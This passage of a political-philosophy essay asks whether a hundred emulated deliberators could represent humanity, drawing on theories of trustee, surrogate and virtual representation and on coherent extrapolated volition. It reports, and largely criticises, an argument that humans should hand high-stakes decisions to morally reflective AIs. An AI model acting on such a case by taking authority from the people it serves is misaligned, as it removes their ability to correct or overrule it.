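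Carlsmith distinguishes two ways of deferring to the deliberators. In concrete deference, we assume they will answer the questions we ask now, such as which theory of well-being is true. In sublime deference, we expect them to think in ways we can't follow about things we can't conceive of. People in 1500 might have expected us to have perfected exorcism by now, and Aristotle might have expected a finished theory of the vegetative soul, but we stopped asking those questions instead of answering them. Carlsmith thinks both attitudes are partly right and that many of our present concepts are good ones, but he suspects that problems such as population ethics and the nature of consciousness may also be abandoned.

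The hundred would work on problems of this kind, and the two attitudes have different consequences for a trustee. With concrete deference, people know what they are handing over. They ask how large the future population should be and get an answer they can compare with what they expected. With sublime deference, they also hand over the choice of questions. They might be told that "population" is a confused idea, then given instructions that make sense only to someone who has replaced it. People who cannot understand a verdict cannot accept it or object to it in any informed way. Pitkin's requirement that the represented count as capable of judgment then means very little, and the trustee becomes more like the guardian of a small child.

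How far this applies to the hundred depends on what the organizers allow. Carlsmith's ten million minds, each vastly larger than a human one, would do 10 billion years of thinking in a thousand years, a million times as much as the hundred would do in a century. With brains of normal size, the hundred would probably reach conclusions that a patient outsider could learn to follow. Spending one more year writing explanations would delay the verdict by about nine hours of outside time. Enlarging their minds might take them further, but would make the explanations harder to follow.

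Deferring to someone's beliefs is also different from letting them decide. A patient can believe a surgeon's forecast and still refuse the operation.

### A conclusion that most people reject

Suppose that after a century, 88 of the hundred deliberators agree that humanity should alter itself so that future people love their own children no more than anyone else's. They argue that favoring one's own children sustains inherited privilege and feuds, and makes people indifferent to strangers' children who need help. When the verdict comes out, four-fifths of living people, about 6.4 billion, reject it.

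Deliberators acting as delegates would drop the proposal. Burke's trustee would listen respectfully and then go ahead, reasoning that a few days of public disgust is a hasty opinion compared with a century of thought. A Madisonian lawmaker would probably have foreseen the reaction and proposed something milder. Pitkin's standard would require the hundred to explain themselves first. If people kept rejecting the idea for years after understanding it, the hundred would no longer be representing them, even if the conclusion were correct.

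Trustees do override the public in real politics. Britain's Parliament suspended the death penalty for murder in 1965 and abolished it in 1969, although most voters wanted to keep it. For decades afterwards, polls found majorities for bringing it back, but voters never elected a parliament that would restore it, though they could have. Burke supported freer trade with Ireland and fewer legal penalties for Catholics, both unpopular in Bristol, and gave up the contest for his seat there in 1780 when he could see that he would lose. In both cases the people represented could get rid of the trustee or undo the decision. They would have no such remedy against an institution that had already altered how parents love, especially if later generations did not want to go back.

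Much depends on why the two sides disagree, which no one could tell from the verdict alone. The deliberators may have found an argument that living people would accept if they had time to study it. Or their judgment may have become distorted over the century, because the 88 grew alike in isolation or the emulations lack some chemical detail that parental love depends on. Or neither side may have made a mistake, and they may simply care about different things.

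The organizers could partly test whether the argument or something else had changed the deliberators' minds. If they had kept a paused copy of each deliberator from the day of the scan, they could wake those copies and give them a year with the full written argument. If most of the copies came to agree, the argument itself would be persuasive to people who had not lived through the century. If most did not, something other than the argument had changed the deliberators. That could still be wisdom that only long experience brings, so the result wouldn't refute the verdict. Because the copies would share any flaw in the emulation, the organizers would also need to put the argument to a random sample of biological parents, who would consider it for a year of ordinary time, a small delay before a permanent change.

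If the argument also persuaded the parents, the case for treating the hundred as trustees would be much stronger, but it would rest largely on the agreement of people outside the computer. If the parents understood the argument and still rejected it, a Burkean would have to explain what the deliberators knew about the parents' interests that the parents did not.

### A trustee with no settled interest to serve

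Burke could have given such an explanation, because he thought people's interests were already there for a careful observer to find. According to Pitkin (1967), in *The Concept of Representation*, he believed in a few broad and fairly fixed interests, mostly economic, such as the agricultural and the mercantile. He saw them as objective, and hardly as belonging to anyone. There was an agricultural interest rather than an interest of farmers, and a whole town shared in just one. (This is also why he thought that a town could have a representative in Parliament without electing one.)

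With interests like these, a trustee's judgment can be right or wrong. If Burke believed that freer Irish trade would make Bristol richer, the city could check twenty years later whether trade through its harbor had grown. Burke and the voters disagreed about the means, but the end stayed the same.

Burke's trustee looks for the decision that best serves the interests of the represented, and those interests don't depend on the trustee. The hundred also have to decide what the interests are. Whatever they decide to do, it will be the best decision under some account of those interests, so they can't fail a test of only whether the decision serves the interests they have themselves identified. A court can check whether the manager of a child's inheritance has lost money, but it could hardly find fault if the manager were also free to decide that poverty is good for children.

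Pitkin's solution doesn't avoid this problem, because she lets a representative go against people's wishes for the sake of their interest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says, in an older version of its article, that objective interests are the key to telling when a representative has overstepped, but that Pitkin never adequately explains how to identify them. Common sense can identify them in a dispute about harbor dues, but the dispute about parental love is entirely about what people's interests are.

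One response is to keep Burke's approach for interests that nearly everyone already has, such as staying alive, not going hungry and being able to change course later. The hundred could properly act as trustees for these interests, and outsiders could check their work. The interest in being able to change course would count heavily against irreversibly altering parental love. But it wouldn't show whether the alteration was a good idea, and most of the questions that need a century are about what to do once people are safe and fed.

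Constructivists, including the political theorist Michael Saward, doubt that interests exist before someone represents them. For Saward, a would-be representative offers people a picture of who they are and what they need, and representation happens when an audience accepts it. This describes the hundred's work fairly well, since they would be proposing interests that nobody had yet thought of. But it gives them no authority to override anyone, because if acceptance creates representation, a verdict that four-fifths of people reject does not represent those people. Thomas Fossen, another theorist, tries to preserve the idea of a group that exists before anyone describes it, so that representatives still have something to respond to. The hundred would be responding to the values people hold now, which the reflection is supposed to improve.

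A defender of the trustee could say instead that people's real interests are whatever they would value after reflecting well. Those interests would again be independent of the hundred, but only if good reflection leads to a single answer. If another hundred, equally honest and patient, would have ended their century prizing parental love above almost everything, then what counts as humanity's interest depends on which group the organizers happened to scan.

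## Would it matter who deliberates if everyone would reach the same conclusion?

The convergence claim is that people with different starting values would reach the same conclusions after enough good reflection. If it is true, a trustee for humanity would have a definite interest to serve. No other premise would help a defender of the hundred as much, because it would no longer matter which people the organizers scanned.

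### What people would want if they knew more

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) asks what goal to give an AI powerful enough to shape the whole future. He starts with a man named Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A would do what he asked but wouldn't help him. Fred's decision is box A, but his volition, the choice he would make if he knew the facts, is box B.

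The AI would work out what humanity as a whole would want if people knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were, and "had grown up farther together". Yudkowsky includes the last condition because people form their values partly by dealing with one another, so the AI shouldn't predict what each person would conclude in isolation. It would then act on the wishes that these improved people share. Like the AI in Christiano's scheme, it would predict people's reflection instead of waiting for them to do it.

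Yudkowsky grades conclusions by their distance from a person's present views. At a short distance, the person would readily agree once someone explained the conclusion. At a medium distance, they would agree only after long education and argument. At a long distance, they would find the conclusion incomprehensible. The hundred's imagined proposal about parental love is at a medium distance at best, since most living people rejected it when they heard it.

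When the improved versions of people disagree, the AI considers how strong and clear each preference is as well as how many people hold it. A weak, confused preference among 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one among 10%. Where the AI cannot predict what humanity would choose, it leaves the options open. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, gives an example. Nearly everyone would want a runaway AI not to kill them, so the AI in the proposal prevents that, but people would still disagree about pizza toppings, so it doesn't interfere with those.

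The scheme therefore needs only partial convergence, and Yudkowsky thought it quite unlikely that there is a single grand moral theory for everyone to find. The hundred could adopt the same rule and give a verdict only where they believed everyone would agree. That would be safer, but they might then give few verdicts. People already agree that a runaway AI shouldn't kill them, and it doesn't take a century of reflection to establish that. The reflection is worth its risks only if it produces agreement on questions that divide people today.

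### One person's values or everyone's

In a footnote to *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future*, Soares guesses that an AI that extrapolated Soares's values alone would do the same, or nearly the same, as one that extrapolated all of humanity's. This is because Soares cares about fairness, moral progress and people's ability to choose their own future, and so on reflection might simply tell the AI to extrapolate everyone. The essay also reports a common view among AI alignment researchers that if they do their job correctly, it shouldn't matter who does it, because good reflection should lead to the same conclusion from any starting point.

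Only the researchers' view is a claim about convergence. One fair-minded person could hand the question to everyone else even if people's values stayed far apart. It still matters who deliberates, though, because that person has to be fair-minded. Soares expects fair-mindedness to be more common among people willing and able to save the world. A lottery among 8 billion people would not select for it, and would sometimes pick someone who would rather rule than hand the question over.

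In the comments, one reader called the idea of a single end point "literally false" and argued that reflection has many stable end points for almost any person or group. The commenter compares morality to several train lines that share a stretch of track and then separate. People with different principles mostly agree on familiar questions because their principles lead to the same answers. But those principles would lead to very different answers in a future where anyone could create a million happy minds in an afternoon, and nothing about the shared stretch shows which line is its true continuation. The commenter was thinking mainly of different ways to extrapolate the same people. Choosing among these ways requires values, so no procedure is neutral, and the commenter was content to accept that.

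Another commenter defended Soares. A Catholic and someone who thinks only pleasure matters want very different worlds today, but the commenter expects Catholicism not to survive full reflection because it is false. The two people's extrapolated values therefore need not conflict. The commenter adds that human brains are very similar and that people's morals have already converged a good deal. On this view, people would probably come to agree about slavery but keep disagreeing about chocolate and vanilla ice cream, where each person can choose for themselves. The commenter accepts that every procedure involves values, but guesses that when the stakes are high, few or none of the choices are arbitrary from a human point of view.

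This dispute rested on a disagreement about what reflection can discover. The defender compared morality to the rules of chess, which people can get wrong. The first commenter answered that looking up the rules of chess settles any doubt about them, but a person could learn everything about fish and still be unsure whether to care about their suffering.

The defender has a strong case when a disagreement comes from a factual mistake. If the Catholic's values depend on God existing, learning that God doesn't exist would change them, and learning that God does exist would change the other person's values. But the hardest questions for the hundred are unlike both slavery and ice cream. People might know all the facts and still disagree about, for example, how many minds the future should contain.

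Nor could everyone just have their own way. The defender thinks the universe is large enough for people to live as they like, but a commenter on Arbital points out that many people care about what happens in the world as a whole, and that satisfying any such wish uses resources that others want. Someone who thinks it a terrible wrong to create beings who suffer won't be content just because nobody creates them in that person's own share of the galaxies.

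### The same person by different routes

Carlsmith argues in *On the limits of idealized values* that even one person may have no single set of values to converge on. He examines the view that something is valuable for a person if, and because, an idealized version of that person would value it. It is hard to say which changes count as idealizing a person and which merely turn them into someone else.

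Suppose a novel contains no falsehoods or logical errors but regularly turns its readers into egoists. A woman who thinks of herself as an altruist learns that it would do the same to her. If she reads it, she will think it showed her a more compelling way to live, but if she doesn't, she can call it brainwashing. Carlsmith finds nothing that would settle which view is right, since on this theory no standard of value exists apart from what an idealized version of her would think.

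Requiring her to read everything eventually doesn't help, because people who take in the same books and experiences in a different order may end up with very different values. She could choose the method of reflection herself, but she may be torn between methods, or pick one that fixes her early opinions in place. She could instead use the method her idealized self would choose, but this is circular, like choosing a voting system by a vote under the best voting system. Almost any process can also lead the people who go through it to approve of it. If someone could brainwash Carlsmith into caring only about paperclips, they could probably also make him regard the brainwashing as enlightenment. So if the hundred finish their century sure that they spent it well, their confidence is weak evidence that they did.

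The length of the process is another arbitrary choice. Carlsmith imagines ten copies of himself thinking for a thousand years, with ten more copies checking each step, and can't see why it shouldn't be a hundred copies or a billion years. Choosing a hundred people and one century is just as arbitrary. A practical project can reasonably stop when more thought isn't worth the time and resources, but its result is then only an estimate of what people would value, which a longer process might have corrected.

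Carlsmith still thinks reflection has some use. Hardly any of a person's plausible idealized selves would devote themselves to eating bricks or torturing cats, so doing either would be a mistake even if those selves disagreed about everything else. One commenter on the essay suggests reflecting in small steps and approving each one before taking it, but warns that in groups the early steps can change the balance of power. The hundred would face this risk in their first year, when they decided who speaks first, how votes count and what everyone should read.

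### A 70/30 model

Suppose that after good reflection 70% of people would hold view A and 30% would hold view B. The organizers choose deliberators by lottery, each deliberator reaches the view they would have reached anyway, and the majority decides.

| Deliberators | Chance that the verdict is B | Average share of humanity that would end up agreeing with the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 58% |
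| 11 | 8% | 67% |
| 21 | 3% | 69% |
| 100 | about 0.001% | 70% |

A larger group protects well against an unlucky draw, but it lowers the chance that the 2.4 billion people who would reach B get the verdict they would endorse, from 30% to almost zero. The average share of people who would agree with the verdict never rises above 70%, however many deliberators the organizers add.

The organizers might look for convergence by running ten groups of a hundred and comparing their verdicts. In this model all ten would almost certainly choose A, and the organizers might conclude that everyone would reach A when nearly a third of humanity would not. They would learn more from the votes inside each group, which would typically be about 70 to 30.

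The model also assumes that living inside the computer doesn't affect the conclusions people reach. Suppose it does, and 60% of emulated people reach B, although only 30% of people would do so outside. One random deliberator then chooses B 60% of the time, and a majority of the hundred does so about 97% of the time. Adding people makes the verdict a more reliable guide to what emulated people would conclude, but that doesn't help if people outside would conclude something different.

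Carlsmith's worry about different routes allows another reading of the same numbers. Perhaps each person would have a 70% chance of ending at A and a 30% chance of ending at B, depending on what they happened to read first. The chances in the table would stay the same, but there would be no fixed minority to overrule. It would then make no difference who deliberates, even though people would not always reach the same conclusion.

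The organizers could distinguish the two cases by running two copies of the same deliberator with different reading lists. If people's end points are fixed, the copies will always agree, while two randomly chosen people will disagree 42% of the time. If chance determines the end points, the copies will also disagree 42% of the time, and the organizers should worry less about whom to scan and more about the reading list.

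If the end points are fixed, the 30% do better when the hundred bargain or divide resources than when they vote. A larger group then helps the minority, because in more than 95% of random draws, between 21 and 39 of the hundred would end at B, which is enough to show roughly how large B's share should be. A single deliberator would not reveal that humanity was divided.

Bargaining has its own dangers, which depend on what happens if talks fail. In a 2023 note on Arbital, Yudkowsky credits Thomas Cederborg with spotting a flaw in one scheme, under which a randomly chosen participant would decide everything if talks failed. Suppose 1% of people sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else, and that hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. For the others, failure would have an expected value of 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01, slightly worse than nothing. They would do better to give the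 1% everything in return for a promise not to create the hell. Choosing one deliberator by lottery to decide for humanity would carry the same 1% risk, with no chance to bargain first.

### Trusting minds that reflect better

A defender of the hundred might give up the claim that everyone would converge and argue that careful thinkers would still decide better than anyone else. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) argues similarly about AIs. Present values probably contain serious mistakes, as Soares also thinks, and people tend to ignore moral conclusions they find strange or inconvenient. The paper argues that AIs could be wiser, faster and more virtuous, and that people should let them make most high-stakes decisions once they have proved trustworthy and good at philosophy. It adds that keeping humans in charge wouldn't preserve today's values anyway,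 since values drift greatly over long periods.

Emulated people would think quickly and have far more time to think than any living philosopher. But they would have ordinary human brains, so they would lack the exceptional virtue that Bentham's Bulldog hopes developers can build into an AI. Vain or clannish people would still be vain or clannish after the scan, at least at first.

Bentham's Bulldog wants the AIs to find and follow moral truths if there are any. If there are none, the rest of humanity's views matter too, because the AIs should then act like a parliament of the views that people would hold after ideal reflection. In the essay's example, 50% of seats go to the view that more total welfare is always better, 30% to versions of the view that nobody has a duty to create extra happy people, and 20% to the view that an extra life is good only above a certain level of welfare.

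But someone has to find out what those shares are. However wise a mind is, it can't learn from moral philosophy alone that 30% of people, rather than 5%, would end up with a certain view. It would need evidence about actual people. The hundred would be a useful sample only if they resembled humanity in whatever determines the views people reach after reflection.

### A correct verdict and a rightful one

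Now suppose that everyone would reach A by any reasonable route, and that the hundred report A. Their verdict is correct in the sense that each of the 8 billion would have reached it too.

A verdict is rightful only if the people who gave it had the right to decide, and the hundred don't gain that right just because everyone would reach the same conclusion. Suppose a woman returns from a year abroad to find that her brother has sold her house for an excellent price, one she admits she would have accepted. She can still complain that the decision wasn't his to make.

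Bentham's Bulldog doubts that this sort of complaint matters much in politics. Nobody thinks scientists need a public vote before deciding which cancer treatments to develop, and few people object that children can't vote. Perhaps taking part in decisions is valuable only because it usually improves them. Even if it matters for its own sake, the stakes might matter more, since the future could contain vastly more digital minds than there are humans.

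The cancer example is weaker than it looks, because researchers and patients already agree on the aim, while the hundred would be choosing humanity's aims. If everyone would reach A, the argument from high stakes is also much weaker, because living people with time to think would reach A themselves. Leaving the decision to them would only delay it, and the long reflection already assumes that humanity can safely wait.

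A defender could answer that most living people would never finish thinking it through, and waiting for them might postpone the benefits of A for generations. That is a fair reason to ask less of them than a century of thought, perhaps only a vote on the finished verdict, but it doesn't justify leaving them out.

Yudkowsky has a rule for humans who claim to know what someone else really wants. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his disagreement is final, and nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's volition while Fred protests. Yudkowsky gives this rule because people are bad at predicting what others would want and too inclined to interfere in other people's lives for their own good. He thinks AIs need different precautions, but emulated people would have both human failings, so the rule should apply to them. The rule would lose its basis if the hundred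 could somehow prove that their prediction was right. The woman's complaint about her house would still stand, because she already grants that her brother was right about the price.

Carlsmith's objection applies even if the prediction is perfect. A friend of his was distressed to think that his idealized self might be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter novels. Carlsmith replies that the friend could reject that self's authority, even if every method of idealizing him led to it. What people would value after long reflection is a fact about them, and they still have to choose how to respond to it. So the hundred could truthfully tell a living nurse that a century of thought would bring her to A, and she could still ask why that should bind her now. She would be unwise to ignore this, because if hearing every argument would change her mind, she is probably missing something, but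 how much weight to give it would be up to her.

If Soares is right about what people care about on reflection, A may include the wish that humanity choose its own future instead of having one imposed on it. The correct verdict for the hundred would then be to leave the decision to the people outside, which the institution could do only by asking them. Yudkowsky allows for a similar case. If people's extrapolated wish was that nobody act on their extrapolated wishes, the AI would replace itself with something they did want, or shut down.

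## Can the deliberators speak for people who did not choose them?

Nobody outside the computer would have voted for the hundred, whether the organizers picked them or held a lottery. That alone does not disqualify them as representatives, because elected politicians often represent people who had no chance to vote for them. A supporter of gun control in rural Wyoming may write to a senator from Connecticut and count on that senator's vote. In 2003 Mansbridge called this surrogate representation, which she defined as representation by someone "with whom one has no electoral relationship" (quoted in Lavi, *Surrogate representation in a comparative perspective*).

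### Representatives from elsewhere

In her 1999 article, Mansbridge cites Mickey Leland, a Black congressman from Houston, Texas. Black people from all over a region tended to contact Black members of Congress, and Leland's district administrator told the political scientist Carol Swain that he "must be the [Black] Congressman for the entire Southwest". Nobody in El Paso or Phoenix had voted for him, and he could have ignored letters from those cities without losing a vote. Surrogates do this work because they believe in a cause or feel responsible for the people who turn to them.

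Surrogates don't have to resemble the people they speak for, but resemblance often helps. Senator Birch Bayh was a surrogate for supporters of the Equal Rights Amendment. He advised them and had great influence over the amendment's progress through the Senate. But the young man on his staff who handled the project reportedly described the women as "hysterical". When Bayh suggested wording modeled on the Fourteenth Amendment, which already guaranteed equal rights regardless of race, the supporters turned it down because they thought it would weaken their amendment.

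Mansbridge adds that if they had had a woman senator as an ally, they might still have kept their wording, but after discussing the risk more thoroughly. She concludes that the worse the communication between a dominant and a subordinate group, the more the subordinate group needs representatives who share its experience.

The hundred and the living would know each other mostly through other people's summaries, whereas Bayh's allies could meet him and decide for themselves how far to trust him. A careless or contemptuous summary could do as much damage as Bayh's assistant did, and by the time anyone complained, the hundred might have based years of argument on that summary.

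### Virtual representation and the American colonists

Eighteenth-century British politicians had a similar idea, which they called virtual representation. Pârvu (2010), in *The Avatars of Virtual Representation*, quotes Burke's 1792 definition of it as "a communion of interests, and a sympathy in feelings and desires" between a group and those who act in its name without being chosen by it. If Bristol and Birmingham have the same interests, Bristol's member of Parliament represents Birmingham too. Burke thought this often worked better than an election, because people may choose the wrong representative but are rarely mistaken about an interest they share.

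Burke was concerned with fixed interests and wise judgment about the good of the nation. Mansbridge also allows surrogates to represent changing preferences and to bargain for one self-interested group against another. She also asks whether each interest has its fair share of surrogates, which Burke did not.

The British government relied on virtual representation when it taxed the American colonies in 1765. Thomas Whately, who drafted the Stamp Act, argued that nine-tenths of Britain's people had no vote either, and that Parliament represented them and the colonists in the same way. Daniel Dulany, a Maryland lawyer, answered that people in Britain without a vote were protected because voters had to pay the same taxes. No voter in England would pay a tax levied only in America, and many might welcome it as a way to lower their own taxes. James Otis of Massachusetts went further and wrote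 that if Manchester and Birmingham had no members of Parliament, they ought to have some.

Dulany's argument is useful for checking the hundred's decisions. Suppose they propose limiting couples to one child so that there are enough resources for everyone to live much longer. The deliberators have no biological bodies, so they would give up nothing, and they might even gain if some of the resources went to computers. The organizers could require the hundred to live under every rule they made, but this would protect the living only from rules that could also burden an emulated person.

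VoegelinView's *The True Sense of the People* points out that Burke himself thought virtual representation inadequate for the American colonists and Irish Catholics. In *A Letter to Sir Hercules Langrishe on the Catholics of Ireland*, Burke wrote that unlimited power over Catholics lay "in the hands of an adverse description", meaning a hostile class. He put the numbers at about two million Catholics and 600,000 to 700,000 Protestants among the common people. Catholics could not vote, so candidates had no reason to respect or fear them, and some landlords refused to let land to them because they were no use at elections.

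The hundred would not need votes from any of the 8 billion people, just as Irish candidates did not need votes from Catholics. But Irish candidates did need Protestant votes, which gave them a reason to favor Protestants at Catholics' expense. No group of living voters would have that kind of power over the hundred, though the owners of the computers might, since they could switch the program off.

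The deliberators have more of what Burke called "sympathy in feelings and desires" with some groups than with others. Emulated people have no general reason to be hostile to biological people. But a religious community that forbids brain scanning believes all hundred deliberators have done something gravely wrong, and the deliberators probably regard the ban as a superstition, so it would be hard to find much sympathy between them.

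### Judging the whole system

Mansbridge judges surrogates by whether the legislature as a whole includes every relevant perspective and gives conflicting interests their proportional weight. She thinks it is a mistake to judge them by the relationship between one representative and one set of voters.

For example, suppose a country has 100 districts of equal size, and 60% of its voters support the Reds while 40% support the Blues. If every district splits 60–40, the Reds win all 100 seats and no Blue voter has a surrogate anywhere. Now suppose the Reds win 60 districts by 80–20 and the Blues win the other 40 by 70–30. The national vote is still 60–40, and the seats now match it. About a quarter of voters still have a local member they voted against, but all of them have surrogates elsewhere.

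The hundred do best on this test, because it doesn't matter who voted for whom. A lottery would usually give large groups roughly their fair share of the seats. But the test requires knowing which interests are at stake and how many people have them. That is possible for interests people already recognize, such as clean water. Nobody knows how many adults would want to live for a thousand years if they thought it through, so nobody could say what share of the hundred should speak for them.

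Surrogates also choose whom to speak for, and some groups end up with no advocate. Many of the hundred might speak for people in extreme poverty while none speaks for the world's prisoners, who number more than ten million. The organizers could look for such gaps and assign deliberators to neglected groups, as courts assign lawyers to defendants. Assigned advocates might work less hard than volunteers, but a prisoner would probably prefer an assigned advocate to none.

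Mansbridge adds that fair proportions are not enough to make a decision legitimate. Minorities also need strong protection for their rights, and either a share of power or interests that cut across one another, so that people who lose on one question can win on another. A parliament votes on hundreds of questions a year, but if the hundred deliver a single verdict on humanity's values, the people who lose have no later vote to win. The organizers could break the verdict into separate questions, but a few of these, such as how many minds the future should contain, would matter far more than the rest.

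### Surrogates with no elections behind them

Even if the hundred passed Mansbridge's test, they would differ from surrogates in a legislature because almost none of the people they represented would have another representative in the deliberation. A voter in El Paso who wrote to Leland also had a local member of Congress. If that member did nothing for her, she could vote for someone else.

Lavi distinguishes two effects surrogates can have. They compensate voters who have no elected representative of their own choice, and they supplement the representation of voters who do, perhaps by taking up an issue that the elected representative neglects. In both cases, the voter took part in an election. Harsgor and Lavi point out in *Surrogate representation* that the idea relies heavily on countries with one member per district. Where everyone votes for national party lists, people may have been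 able to vote for their surrogate but chosen another party. The hundred have neither districts nor party lists. Each of them has the same relation to all 8 billion people, so nobody has a representative of their own for the surrogates to supplement.

The surrogates would also have no voters, so nobody could rely on the votes of others who share their interests, as people without a vote sometimes can. Houston's voters could remove Leland, and many Black voters there presumably wanted much the same from Congress as Black voters in El Paso did. If he had stopped working for what they all wanted, Houston could have voted him out, and El Paso would have benefited. Dulany made the same point about Birmingham, which depended on voters elsewhere to resist bad taxes. According to Pârvu, Burke never thought of virtual representation as entirely independent of elections, even when he called it superior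 to them.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves open whether it would matter if surrogates completely replaced representatives who make promises to voters. The cases of Leland and Birmingham suggest that it would matter a great deal, because surrogates can be trusted further when someone who shares the interests of the people they speak for can dismiss them.

A defender could reply that people would still have their national governments, and that the hundred would be an extra voice alongside these, much as Leland was for El Paso. This is a good reply if governments are free to reject the verdict, but it fails if an institution carries out the verdict regardless, because a citizen's own government would then have no power to act on her complaint.

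### Representation as a claim

Charities and activists regularly speak for people who didn't elect them. Montanaro has studied these self-appointed representatives. As the political theorist John Dryzek summarizes Montanaro's view, it matters enormously how the charity Oxfam behaves, but not that nobody elected it. That seems right for an organization that can only try to persuade, because governments can ignore Oxfam if it misjudges what poor farmers need.

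Theories about unelected spokespeople fit the hundred more closely than theories about legislatures do. Michael Saward, the constructivist who thinks representation depends on an audience's acceptance, divides every claim to represent into five parts. A maker tells an audience that someone, the subject, stands for an object, which is a picture of the people represented. The fifth part, the referent, is the people themselves, who may not match the picture. The remark about Leland was a claim of this kind.

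| Part of the claim | The remark about Leland | The claim about the hundred |
|---|---|---|
| Maker | His district administrator | The organizers |
| Subject | Leland | The hundred |
| Object | A single Black constituency across the Southwest | Humanity as it would be after reflection |
| Referent | The Black people who lived there | The 8 billion people now alive |
| Audience | Carol Swain and her readers | The institution, the press and anyone else who listens |

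The gap between the constituency as portrayed (the object) and the actual people (the referent) is much greater for the hundred. Someone who doubted that Black people in Phoenix and Houston formed one constituency could ask them, but nobody can interview humanity as it would be after a century of thought. The organizers could answer almost any complaint from living people by saying that the hundred represent what those people would become.

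According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Saward thinks a claim to represent people is democratically legitimate only if there is evidence that the appropriate constituencies, not just any audience, accept it under reasonable conditions of judgment. The represented should have the final say. The hundred are therefore representatives in the view of the institution that accepts them, but its acceptance gives them no democratic standing with anyone else.

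He also asks whether a claimant looks independent, with sincere convictions and no troubling obligations. Activists can often show this by living on small donations. The hundred would find this harder, because they would owe their existence to whoever paid for the computers.

Critics have called the constructivist approach a "normative dead end". If representatives shape what people want, people's approval may show only that the representatives are persuasive. The political theorist Lisa Disch answers that we should examine the conditions in which people form their views, including who gets to make claims and what chance others have to respond. Suppose the institution spends a month advertising the verdict and 70% of adults then say they accept it. Disch would ask whether opponents had the same money and airtime, and whether anyone could obtain the hundred's records to look for weak arguments.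 If neither was true, the 70% would be poor evidence that the hundred spoke for these people.

### Becoming a representative without agreeing to it

Wendy Salkin goes further in separating representative status from anyone's consent. She defines an informal political representative as someone whom an audience treats as speaking or acting for a group, although no election or systematized selection procedure gave them that role. She calls this process audience conferral. An audience can confer the role by treating a person's statements as the group's own, regarding the person as a credible source on what the group wants, relying on their word about it, or inviting them to stand in for the group when its interests are at stake.

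A worldwide lottery would be a systematized procedure, so the hundred might not count as informal representatives in Salkin's sense. They clearly would if the organizers chose people they admired. In either case, the institution could treat the verdict as humanity's own without asking anyone living. Salkin insists that this is not authorization. Conferral depends on how an audience behaves, and it gives the representative influence whether or not the group wanted that. The institution could therefore give the hundred power by announcing that humanity has decided, but the announcement could not give them a right to it.

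People can also become representatives without agreeing to it. Salkin calls them conscripted if they don't know that an audience treats them as spokespeople, or know and don't want it. Because the hundred emulated people run much faster than the outside world, they could easily be conscripted without knowing it. Suppose a newspaper quotes an emulated nurse's remark from an interim report on Monday, and health ministries begin to cite her as speaking for the world's nurses. If the news reaches her on Tuesday, she will already have been their spokesperson for nearly three years of her own life.

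An emulated person might also be made a representative without consenting to it. Imagine a woman who agrees at forty to let researchers scan her brain after her death, expecting them to study dementia. She dies at seventy-five and wakes among 99 strangers, who tell her that she is there to help settle humanity's values. She can refuse to speak or vote, but if the institution later announces that humanity's hundred representatives have reached a verdict, it will still be counting her as one of them.

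Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, imagine a company that builds an emulation called Emma from the brain scans of thousands of eager volunteers. The volunteers consented to the scans, but Emma could not consent before she existed. The company erases her memories, tricks her into thinking she has escaped into the real world, and adjusts her mind until she holds the values it wants and feels that they are her own. For office work, it starts her in a state where she believes she has just returned from a pleasant vacation. Emma is a composite worker rather than a copy of one person or a representative, but organizers could use the same methods to produce a hundred deliberators who were glad to serve.

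That possibility weakens one of the safeguards Salkin proposes. She thinks an audience may treat someone as speaking for a group only if four conditions hold:

- It is reasonable to believe that the person knows enough to speak for the group in that context.
- The person is willing.
- The group has authorized the person, or would do so.
- Any presumption against treating the person as a representative has been answered.

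Salkin admits that these conditions are hard to meet. The hundred might know enough about living people in the first decade but too little in the last. Their willingness would mean little if the organizers had edited their minds or could restart them from an earlier state whenever they refused. A person who agreed to this particular role before the scan, and whose mind nobody had altered, would come much closer to meeting the second condition.

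A defender could argue that the plan meets the "or would do so" part of the third condition because people would authorize the hundred if they had reflected for a century themselves, but Yudkowsky's rule about Fred counts against that claim too. It seems more sensible to ask whether people would authorize the hundred now if someone explained the plan to them. The institution can ask living adults directly, so it has little excuse for guessing their answers.

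Salkin also argues that informal representatives have duties to the group, such as consulting it, being open about what they do, and welcoming criticism and dissent. A conscripted deliberator could take these duties seriously and still find them almost impossible to carry out at her speed.

### Representing arguments instead of people

Dryzek and his colleague Simon Niemeyer suggest a way to avoid claiming that a few people stand for billions. They argue that deliberations in international bodies such as the World Trade Organization are better understood as representing discourses, by which they mean sets of concepts and categories that carry certain assumptions, judgments and dispositions. Nobody elects these bodies, and not everyone affected could take part, but it may be possible to include every important way of thinking about the subject.

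This suits a small group unusually well. There are thousands of peoples and religious communities, but perhaps only a dozen or two widely shared ways of thinking about the long-term future. One might be that nature should be preserved, another that growth and discovery are the purpose of civilization, and a third that duties to ancestors or to God come before both. The organizers could ask several thousand people around the world to rank statements about the future, and look for clusters of people with similar rankings. With ten discourses, each could have ten deliberators, so no one would have to represent a discourse alone, as the only Quechua speaker would have to represent a people.

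Outsiders could also check the result more easily. The hundred could publish a few pages setting out the case for leaving nature alone, and people who hold that view could judge whether it is stated fairly. They would find it much harder to judge whether an emulated person still resembles 80 million others after ninety years. Deliberators could change their own minds and still be required to state the case well, as a good lawyer can argue for a client she disagrees with.

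Giving each discourse equal seats suits a discussion but not a vote. Suppose three of the ten discourses appeal to 85% of adults and the other seven share the remaining 15%. Those seven would still have 70 of the hundred votes. The organizers could weight the votes by each discourse's number of adherents, but many people hold parts of several discourses. A farmer may want medicine to advance as fast as possible and also want no change in how children are born, and it is not obvious which discourse to count him under.

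Some people also have a lot at stake but no discourse that expresses it. Before sexual harassment had a name, a survey of how people thought about work would probably have missed it, although many women would have recognized it from experience. Deliberators chosen for their command of existing arguments could similarly overlook harms that have no name yet in a new plan for the future.

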